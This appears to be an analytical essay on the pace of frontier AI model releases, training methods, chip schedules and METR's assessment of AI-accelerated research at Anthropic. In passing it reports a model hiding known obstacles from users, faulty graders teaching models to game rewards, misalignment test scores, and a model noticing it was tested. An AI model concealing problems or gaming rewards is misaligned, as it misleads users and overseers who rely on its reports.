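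Launching models more often can make a lab's progress appear to speed up even when its research has not. Suppose a lab's models improve by a steady 12 points a year. If it launches once a year, its public model is on average six months old and six points behind its latest work. If it switches to monthly launches, the average gap falls to half a point. A daily plot of its best public model would therefore show an extra rise of 5.5 points during the switch.

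Epoch AI dealt with this by interpolating daily values along a straight line between each record-setting model and the next. In the example, yearly and monthly launches then lie on the same line, and the false acceleration disappears. Daily values also keep a month with five launches from counting five times as much as a month with one. The conclusions held with this method and with three other ways of preparing the data.

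Interpolation cannot correct for labs releasing finished models sooner after training than they used to. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 one month after training ended instead of seven, the model would have appeared on the chart six months earlier, and progress up to that date would have looked faster. If labs in general shortened this wait, it would look like a one-time burst of progress.

The acceleration that Epoch AI found began when reasoning models arrived in September 2024, before most of the recent shortening of release cycles. In the September edition, the leading score rose 13.4 points between o1-mini, the first record-setting reasoning model, and GPT-5 in August 2025. That rise took five steps, an average of one every 66 days. From GPT-5 to Fable 5 in June 2026, the score rose 12.5 points in seven steps, an average of one every 44 days. Records came 50% more often, but each raised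 the score by about a third less, so the yearly rate stayed just under 15 points. The result depends somewhat on where the period is divided. Moving the boundary two months later, to GPT-5 Pro, gives 13 points a year before it and 18 after, so a mild speed-up in 2026 remains possible.

### How often a lab's best score rises

Another approach is to ignore launches and look only at the dates when a lab beats its own best result. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) does this to get a realistic schedule for a simulation of the AI market. It uses Epoch AI's archive to track each lab's best score on each benchmark, and averages the intervals between improvements. The median of these averages across benchmarks was 2.6 months for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic, 3.0 for xAI, 3.6 for Google and 4.8 for Meta.

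The team left out four benchmarks whose results change too often to reflect new models, and ignored results on three others after they saturated. Twenty benchmarks remained, but Meta had usable results on only nine and xAI on eight. OpenAI's average of 4.4 months is far above its median because on a few benchmarks it went a long time without improving.

For OpenAI and Anthropic the medians are about 78 and 88 days. Both are longer than the average gaps between their recent flagships, which are 58 days for OpenAI since GPT-5 and 70 for the Opus line. Many launches therefore don't seem to raise a lab's best score on a given benchmark. The comparison is loose, though, because the benchmark data go back to 2023, when releases were rarer, and not every model is tested on every benchmark. Both factors could lengthen the medians. Counting any rise as an improvement, even a fraction of a point that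 could be luck, could shorten them. Because the method pools all the years, it can't show whether improvements are becoming more frequent.

### Why capability is getting harder to measure

All of these results need tests that the newest models can still fail. By early 2026, few of METR's original tasks met that condition. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to half, and when the model completes almost every task, the estimate depends more on the statistical method. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. At five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, a 20% reduction is equivalent to about 1.6 points, or six weeks of progress at the trend, which is nearly as large as the gain from a typical release.

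METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. In *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America relayed *MIT Technology Review*'s account of the changes. The original plot had shown the time horizon doubling every four months, which agrees well with 14 ECI points a year. The new version adds tasks that are more open-ended and others that are much longer, for which METR had to estimate how long a person would need.

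Longer tasks solve the problem of saturation, but they are harder to time and grade. Timing a skilled person on a job of several weeks is slow and expensive, and estimating the time instead adds error. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so people have to judge the results. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some capabilities still improved exponentially, but mostly in work that a computer can check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

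Hong (2026) found the same divide in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two models at the top of the ECI. A five-point gain on the ECI is evidence of a better model, but it doesn't show how much more of a job the model can take over.

### The charge of release inflation

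Many users suspect that a good share of model launches are marketing. In *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”* (TMTPost, 2026), Xia Qi calls the problem "release inflation" and argues that launches have become a performance target for the labs. Google named its Gemini 4 models Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon within about two months, and users joked that it was trying to complete the periodic table. Xia also finds that demonstrations now feature the same slides, spreadsheets and code, and that users notice less and less difference between one model and the next.

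Xia's main example is GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning benchmark. But when the developer Theo Browne had Astra spend eleven days rewriting a widely used programming tool to make it faster, he got nothing usable. Astra spent the first week shrinking the code and left the tool 56% slower. That is one project, but OpenAI's own tests also found a regression. When Astra met a known obstacle in a long task, it kept this from the user 22% of the time, compared with 11% for its predecessor.

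Version numbers are an unreliable guide to how much a model has improved. GPT-5.1 scored no higher than GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 Instant, released nine months after GPT-5, scored well below it at 143.6. GPT-5.2 scored 3.7 points higher than GPT-5.1. GPT-6 is numbered like a new generation, but it scored only about four points higher than GPT-5.6 in the edition that Lee described. Xia reports that OpenAI had planned a GPT-6.1 Astra for October, but stopped it because of safety and alignment problems and released a reworked model as GPT-6.2.

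The best reply to the wider complaint is that small improvements add up, and people who upgrade at every release are badly placed to notice. When GPT-5 came out, it was only 2.5 points ahead of o3-pro, OpenAI's strongest model from two months before. But Epoch AI calculated that its time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. GPT-4's had been 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and both gains fit the long-term trend. GPT-5's gain felt smaller in large part because OpenAI had released other models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. No single upgrade between Opus 4 and Opus 5 added more than 5.5 points, but together they added 18.6 in 14 months.

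Outside testers also find improvement in launches that Xia treats as routine. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested November's new models on 206 professional tasks, from chip design to law. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite the model's weakness in software engineering, and called Gemini 4 Neon "an impressive improvement" that was "still overrated".

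A release can also bring a cheaper model, which the ECI doesn't reflect because price is not part of the score. Gemini 3.7 Flash set no record when it came out in August 2026, but it scored 157.1, above Gemini 3.1 Pro, the more expensive model Google had released less than six months earlier.

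## Training methods, software and chips that shorten the cycle

A lab can release a better model within weeks if it doesn't repeat the whole development process. It can reuse an old base model, train several successors at once, or release a version while training continues. Some of these methods bring releases closer together without making any single model quicker to develop.

### More training on an old base

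Post-training can be much shorter than pre-training. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that pre-training its V3 model took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on its 2,048 chips. To make the reasoning model R1, it trained the V3 base further on 512 chips. According to the version of the R1 technical report published in *Nature* in September 2025, this took about 198 hours for a trial model and 80 hours for R1 itself, or about 12 days in total. The two runs and the data preparation used 147,000 chip-hours, less than 6% of V3's pre-training. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 25 days after V3. R1 took longer than 12 days to develop, because that figure leaves out earlier experiments, but DeepSeek had already finished pre-training, the slowest step.

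New data from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the two companies worked in a similar way for years. The data are on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −log p over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's figures to help labs agree on shared safety standards (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's curve. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it separates the quality of a base model from what a lab does to it later.

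Three successive Claude Sonnet models, released about four months apart in 2024 and early 2025, had the same loss of 0.279, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, and scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the same index. These results show that a lab could make large improvements without a better base model. They don't prove that a lab reused the same one, since two different base models can predict text equally well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

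Better post-training can sustain a good deal of progress in open-weight models without better bases, but the fastest progress needs both. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose bases predict text equally well. Their ECI scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed labs.

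OpenAI's pretraining loss seems to have started falling faster in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. It has improved since GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI measured it on a small set of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the acceleration is an artifact of the measurement. If it is real, OpenAI's 2026 releases are more than new post-training on an old model.

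The losses of Anthropic's models also fell in 2026, from 0.250 for Fable 5 in June to 0.248 for Fable 5.1 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. A lab can make small improvements like these by pre-training an existing base model on more data instead of starting again. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is the Fable 5 base with more training and that Opus 5.5 probably uses a new base, though Anthropic has confirmed neither.

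### Reinforcement learning with automatic checks

Reinforcement learning used to depend heavily on people's judgments of a model's answers, which take time to collect. In mathematics and programming, software can score the answers instead. The model writes many solutions to each problem, and the software compares each final answer with the correct one or runs the code against a set of tests. The cycle of attempts, scoring and training can then repeat without waiting for human raters.

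DeepSeek's method for R1 scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and four are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less so. DeepSeek's trial model, which learned from automatic rewards alone, improved from 15.6% to more than 70% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

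If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A lab therefore needs tasks that its current model solves only sometimes, and it has to replace them as the model improves. That moves some of the work from rating answers to building environments, each of which combines a task, the tools for it and an automatic grader. Anthropic uses thousands of them, according to 机器之心. A mistake in one grader can teach the model to earn points in ways its makers did not intend, and faster training does not speed up the search for such mistakes. Kaplan has linked some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

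### Small models from large ones

Distillation shortens the post-training of smaller models. The smaller model learns from a teacher model that already finds good solutions, rather than discovering them by trial and error as in reinforcement learning. In its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba compared the two methods, starting from the same partly trained model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and distillation took 1,800. The distilled model also scored higher on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, with 74.4% against 67.6%.

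In the cheaper method, the student model generates its own answers and the teacher model supplies its probabilities for each next token. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas an automatic grader scores only the whole solution. This probably explains much of the difference in cost.

A lab with one new large model can quickly fill out a family of cheaper ones this way, which adds to the broad release counts. The method may also help with flagships if the lab has an even larger model for them to learn from. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the base model behind Anthropic's larger Mythos line, though this is another guess.

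### Several runs at once

A short gap between releases is poor evidence of a short development time, because a lab can develop several models at once. If a model takes 24 weeks from the first experiment to launch, a lab that works on one at a time will release a model every 24 weeks. If the lab instead starts a new one every six weeks, it will have four in progress and release one every six weeks. Overlapping the work takes more chips and staff, and each team has to begin before it can learn from the models just ahead of it.

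Labs can also split the work on a single model. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek trained six specialists from one base model, according to its technical report, covering mathematics, programming, general reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. It then used their output to train one general model, which went through a further round of reinforcement learning. When the specialists train in parallel, that stage takes only as long as the slowest one. A team can also improve one specialist without redoing the others.

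机器之心 reports that Anthropic post-trained Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 as one batch. Fable 5.2 came out 48 days after Opus 5.5, but because work on the two models overlapped, Anthropic may have spent little of that time developing Fable 5.2 from scratch.

The batch also offers some evidence that relying on post-training instead of better bases may have a drawback. Kaplan expects that labs under a limit on pre-training could turn to smaller bases with very heavy reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest of the four models scored 3.19, the largest scored 2.67, and the other two fell in between. This suggests that larger bases respond better to alignment training. Kaplan treats the result as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to notice that it was being tested.

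### Launching before the end

A training run produces usable checkpoints long before its last day, and a lab can release one whenever it is good enough. Customers then don't have to wait for the finished model, but they may get a preview that is soon out of date. Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to April 9, May 6 and June 17, with ECI scores of 144.0, 142.5 and 146.2. The margins of error overlap, so the May version may not have been worse than the April version, but there is no sign that it was better.

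DeepSeek described V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, as an experimental step towards its next design. It used a method of handling long texts that needs less computation. V3.2 followed 63 days later with the same architecture and more post-training. Epoch AI scored the two models at 144.7 and 144.6 on its general index. Much of the later work went into tool use, which the index may barely measure, so the extra training may have brought improvements that the scores don't show.

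Labs can also hold back a checkpoint. In August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost exactly the same as that of Fable 5.2, which came out three months later. The internal model scored 175.8 on the company's index and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. 机器之心 does not report whether the two share a base. If they do, Anthropic could have launched a somewhat weaker model earlier but chose to wait.

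### Agent software changes almost daily

Many people now use models through agent software, which gives a model tools, files and instructions and lets it work over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples used for software development. Developers can change this software with ordinary programming, without a training run, so it can improve on most working days while the model stays the same.

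*Claude Code Release Pulse* (AR, 2026) counted 385 versions of Claude Code in Anthropic's public log between April 2, 2025 and September 3, 2026. Seventeen of these are dated to the day the log began and do not represent a real day of releases. The other 368 came out at an average of one every 34 hours. Anthropic released versions on 258 days, about half the days in the period, including only six Sundays.

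The log was still growing at that rate in the autumn. Anthropic (2026) lists updates on seven of the twelve days from October 30 to November 10. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) had reached version 2.1.335 by December 3, 75 version numbers after the last one in AR's count. Over the same three months, Anthropic released two flagship models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

Codex is updated almost as often. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists nine versions of its command-line program from October 27 to November 18, and six of the desktop app. Test builds can come even closer together, and Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI* shows two released eight hours apart in September.

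Few of these updates would count as releases if they were models. AR sorted more than 5,000 log entries by their first word and found that fixes have made up at least 56% of entries since February 2026, while the share starting with "added" fell from 41% in July 2025 to between 6% and 10%. AR also found that April 2025 and August 2026 had almost the same number of versions, 27 and 28, but 56 and 735 entries. Comparing the version counts is misleading because most of April's versions came from the day the log began. The growth in entries is more interesting, though the team may also have started recording changes more thoroughly.

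Some small changes do affect how well the model works. In early November, Anthropic began to show Claude only the start and end of long background commands, which leaves more room for the rest of the task. It also began telling Claude to retry with a narrower request or tell the user when a safeguard stops one of its helper agents. Previously, Claude might have done the work itself. Claude Code would therefore have behaved differently in November than in October, even with identical weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cautions that benchmark scores also depend heavily on the software around a model.

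A new model can arrive in the same stream of updates as changes to the program that uses it. According to the log, Fable 5.2 became the default Fable model on November 9, and many users of Fable 5.1 were moved to it at once. OpenAI told developers that it would regularly update GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with extra training for programming, without changing the model's name. Users who notice an improvement may have no easy way to tell whether the program or the model has changed.

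### More runs from the same chips

Labs use their chips both to serve customers and to develop new models, so more efficient serving frees chips for research. A lab with 100,000 chips might use 60,000 of them to serve customers. If it could handle the same requests with a third fewer chips, it would have 60,000 for research instead of 40,000 and could run 50% more experiments. More efficient serving also speeds up reinforcement learning directly, because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts at tasks.

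Improvements to code can take effect quickly, while new chips must first be manufactured and installed in data centers. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, developers can use a better training algorithm in their next run, and a better serving method lowers costs immediately.

One recent example is FlashAttention-4, a program for the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. In March 2026 it reached 71% of the theoretical speed of Nvidia's B200 chip, according to SwiftAlerts, which argued that cheaper training means more cycles per quarter. But if this step takes a fifth of the running time and becomes 1.5 times as fast, the whole run gets only about 7% shorter. Labs need many such improvements to shorten training much, and they can end up using the freed chips to serve growing customer demand instead.

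### Nvidia's move to yearly chips

Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips for training AI, used to introduce a new design about every two years. In May 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company had moved to a one-year schedule. Its introductions since then have fit that schedule.

| Generation | Launch | Months since previous | Main changes | First systems for customers |
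|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | March 2022 | 22 | 8-bit arithmetic for AI models | October 2022 |
| Blackwell | March 2024 | 24 | Two joined chips, 4-bit arithmetic, racks of 72 that work as one | Early 2025 |
| Blackwell Ultra | March 2025 | 12 | Half as much memory again, faster 4-bit arithmetic | July 2025 |
| Rubin | January 2026 | 10 | A new type of memory, with almost three times the bandwidth | Planned for the second half of 2026 |

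Chip generations differ in how much they help training. Arithmetic with fewer bits is faster but less exact, so labs have to adapt their methods before they benefit. Nesov notes that Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in an 8-bit format as in the 16-bit one that many labs have used, whereas the ratio on older chips was about two. A lab that kept its 16-bit software would miss much of the improvement. Blackwell Ultra added little speed in the formats then common in training, and its extra memory helped mostly with serving large models.

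New AI chips take months to come into use after launch. Nvidia had to correct a manufacturing problem with Blackwell in the summer of 2024, and the cloud company CoreWeave opened the first 72-chip racks to customers in February 2025, eleven months after the launch. OpenAI's large site in Abilene, Texas, received its first racks that June. Blackwell Ultra took less than four months to reach CoreWeave because it fitted into much the same racks. A big training run needs tens of thousands of chips, far more than the first racks provide.

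Anthropic and OpenAI release several flagships within one chip generation, so new chips can't explain each release, but they can make every training run shorter. A Hopper chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take 29 days on 100,000 Hopper chips and almost four months on 25,000. On 100,000 Blackwell chips, each a little over twice as fast, it would take 13 days.

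The number of chips therefore matters at least as much as their design, and that number has grown quickly. Josh You of Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's spending has tripled each year. Because data centers open throughout the year, a lab's computing power can also grow between chip generations.

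### Compute against algorithms

Kaplan wrote in December that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, often considerably fewer. Many outsiders had expected a leading model in 2026 to use more than that. Kaplan concluded that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run.

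The statement shows that a lab can now make a leading model with a training run short enough to fit between two releases. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN cites. The statement doesn't specify which models fall below the figure. Nesov observes that "most" is consistent with Mythos, Fable and perhaps Opus 5.5 all using more. These are among the models that matter most for the frontier.

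Developing a model also takes more computation than its final training run. Anthropic uses computation for failed experiments, for generating training data and for larger models that may serve as teachers. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with small final runs if many experiments precede them. The figure may not apply to other companies. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that his company trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he has no access to their training data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

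Ho and colleagues tried to measure algorithmic progress across the industry. They related a model's capability C to its training computation F by a simple formula:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more computation, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The team estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had used the same methods and data to train models of several sizes, so the differences in capability should come from computation alone. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b for the leading models rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

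On this estimate, if a model took 60 days to train, a lab could train an equally capable one a year later in about 10 days on the same chips. Or it could train for 60 days again and get a better model. I converted the study's units using the two models that fix the index's scale, and found that a year of better algorithms would add about 7 ECI points. Leading models were improving by about 13 points a year at the time, so algorithms would account for roughly half of the improvement and larger training runs for the rest. *My picture of the present in AI* gives algorithms a somewhat larger share, perhaps 60% or 80%, but this is a judgment rather than a measurement.

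The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Separate estimates from the three Llama generations give factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the highest result but had no good reason to drop it. They also assumed, but could not test, that better methods help small and large training runs equally. The 2025 paper on verifying agreements uses an earlier estimate, a factor of three.

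The team left out distilled models because the compute used to train a student model doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher. That was sensible for measuring algorithms, but it excludes one of the main ways labs now produce new models for release. The data also end in 2025, before pretraining loss at OpenAI began to fall faster. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that METR's analysis found no matching acceleration in capability scores, and researchers disagree about why.

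For a lab that releases a flagship every 60 days, better algorithms make the same computation about 34% more effective from one release to the next, on the central estimate. Over the same period, hardware gives about 4% more computation per dollar if its price-performance improves by 1.3 times a year. A fourfold yearly increase in spending adds about 26%, though part of that money goes to serving customers. At the extremes of Ho and colleagues' range, algorithms could contribute anything from nothing to 90% over 60 days.

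## How far AI speeds up its own development

The researchers who develop better algorithms at the leading labs now hand much of their work to AI. If this makes them faster, each model helps them build the next one sooner, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Labs that benefit should then release models more often.

On June 19, 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) argued that if AI can improve itself even in a very limited way, labs should be shipping models and products more often. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else, not even at labs that had seemed to be catching up in 2025. *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, had made a similar argument in February. OpenAI had just replaced its December Codex model with a much stronger one after less than two months, and the post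 supposed that after a few more updates the next might take only a month. OpenAI's flagship models have not followed that pattern, and the gap before GPT-6.2 Astra in November was 75 days.

Release counts by SwiftAlerts supported Mollick's argument in June, but by the autumn Google and Meta had sped up too. This weakens the argument but does not refute it, because Google and Meta also have AI that writes code and may have begun to benefit from it later. However, if the argument fits both a difference in release pace between labs and the disappearance of that difference, release dates are a weak test of it.

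Several other causes, including rising revenue, could also have produced the pattern Mollick saw. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- or fourfold. The added revenue pays for more chips, more experiments and more models in development at once.

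Staffing and management also affect how quickly a lab releases models. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers were leaving Google DeepMind, at least one of them for Anthropic, and that Google's pace of model development seemed to be lagging. Such moves can help one lab and hurt another even if AI does none of the research. Managers can also shorten the release cycle by having teams work in parallel, or by launching each improvement when it is ready instead of saving several for a bigger launch. Telling these causes apart requires information from inside a lab.

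### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A team from METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed the team measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

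The team saw scores for models that Anthropic had never released, though it did not ask to try those models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that one of the most useful facts was the date on which each model became available to most employees. A model can help with research for months before the public sees it, so launch dates may give a badly wrong picture of when a lab's progress sped up.

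METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team held this view, and METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and the choice of method matters more. METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 by changing the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. Such an index has no natural unit, so a method that stretches the top of the scale makes recent gains look larger.

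*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

It also matters whether Anthropic's scores jumped once or began to climb faster. The company's Mythos models are larger than its Opus models, and a larger model can raise scores without making the next improvement arrive sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change, could fit the public models alone. The unreleased models fit that explanation badly, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A pseudonymous reader, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump followed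 by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one. If the jump was a one-time event, 1.63 is the better guide to how fast Anthropic will progress.

A doubling at Anthropic is compatible with the fairly steady rise of the public record since late 2024, because that record follows whichever lab is ahead and excludes unreleased models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later change. But Claude Fable 5.2, released four days after METR published, scored well above Epoch AI's trend, as one would expect if METR was right.

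### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but called this substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in the start of the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest.

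A sudden rise in the rate of progress is not by itself a sign that AI is doing research. The 2024 rise that Epoch AI found roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and can be explained without self-improvement. METR's argument that AI is the cause this time therefore has to rest on other evidence, most of which readers cannot see.

One objection concerns the chips used for experiments, as opposed to those used for training the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power. He uses a model in which software progress depends on research labour L and research compute C:

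progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If compute stays the same, labour has to rise 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. If compute rises in step with labour, each only has to double. The doubling of labour then multiplies the rate of progress by 1.46 and the doubling of compute multiplies it by 1.37, for a combined factor of 2. After counting the extra compute separately, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

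Tadepalli's argument is consistent with METR's finding on training compute, because a lab can expand its experiments without speeding up the growth of its final training runs. The dispute is also partly about how much credit AI deserves. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI was still an indirect cause. But the distinction matters in practice because, if Tadepalli is right, a limit on research compute would slow a lab considerably even if its AI kept improving.

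### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of its conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

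Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR on the causes and on its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Seeing the hidden evidence might not settle either question, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR disclosed other limits. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

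### Anthropic's own estimate

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI assistance had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this than before, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to show further improvement.

The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

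Anthropic and METR measured slightly different things. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared recent progress with progress before October 2025. Suppose the old rate was 1, the new rate is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without the additional help from AI, the rate would be 1.2, so that help makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's public statement could therefore be true even if METR's central estimate is right. The old rate already included some help from AI, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure.

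A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a lab crosses this threshold when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has.

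METR separately examined the models Anthropic had on July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What the labs' internal figures count

Labs have published more dramatic figures about their use of AI, but most of these measure something narrower than the speed of research. Tom's Hardware reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software. The table below gives some of Anthropic's other figures.

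| Measure | Earlier | Later | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 1× (before 2025) | 8× (second quarter of 2026) | Quantity of code, regardless of its value |
| Success on the hardest, least specified coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | Tasks completed, however long they would take a person |
| Faster training code in a recurring test | About 3× (Opus 4, May 2025) | About 52× (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | Running time of the test code, not of Anthropic's actual training |
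| Research work Claude could lead | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Work within the model's ability, whether or not it led any of it |
| Employees' estimate of their own speed with AI | – | About 12× (October 2026) | Emoji votes in informal polls |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An engineer with an AI assistant may write longer programs, or build tools that weren't worth the effort before. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure is still informative. He finds that if each new line is as useful as an old one, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. That is a large assumption, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

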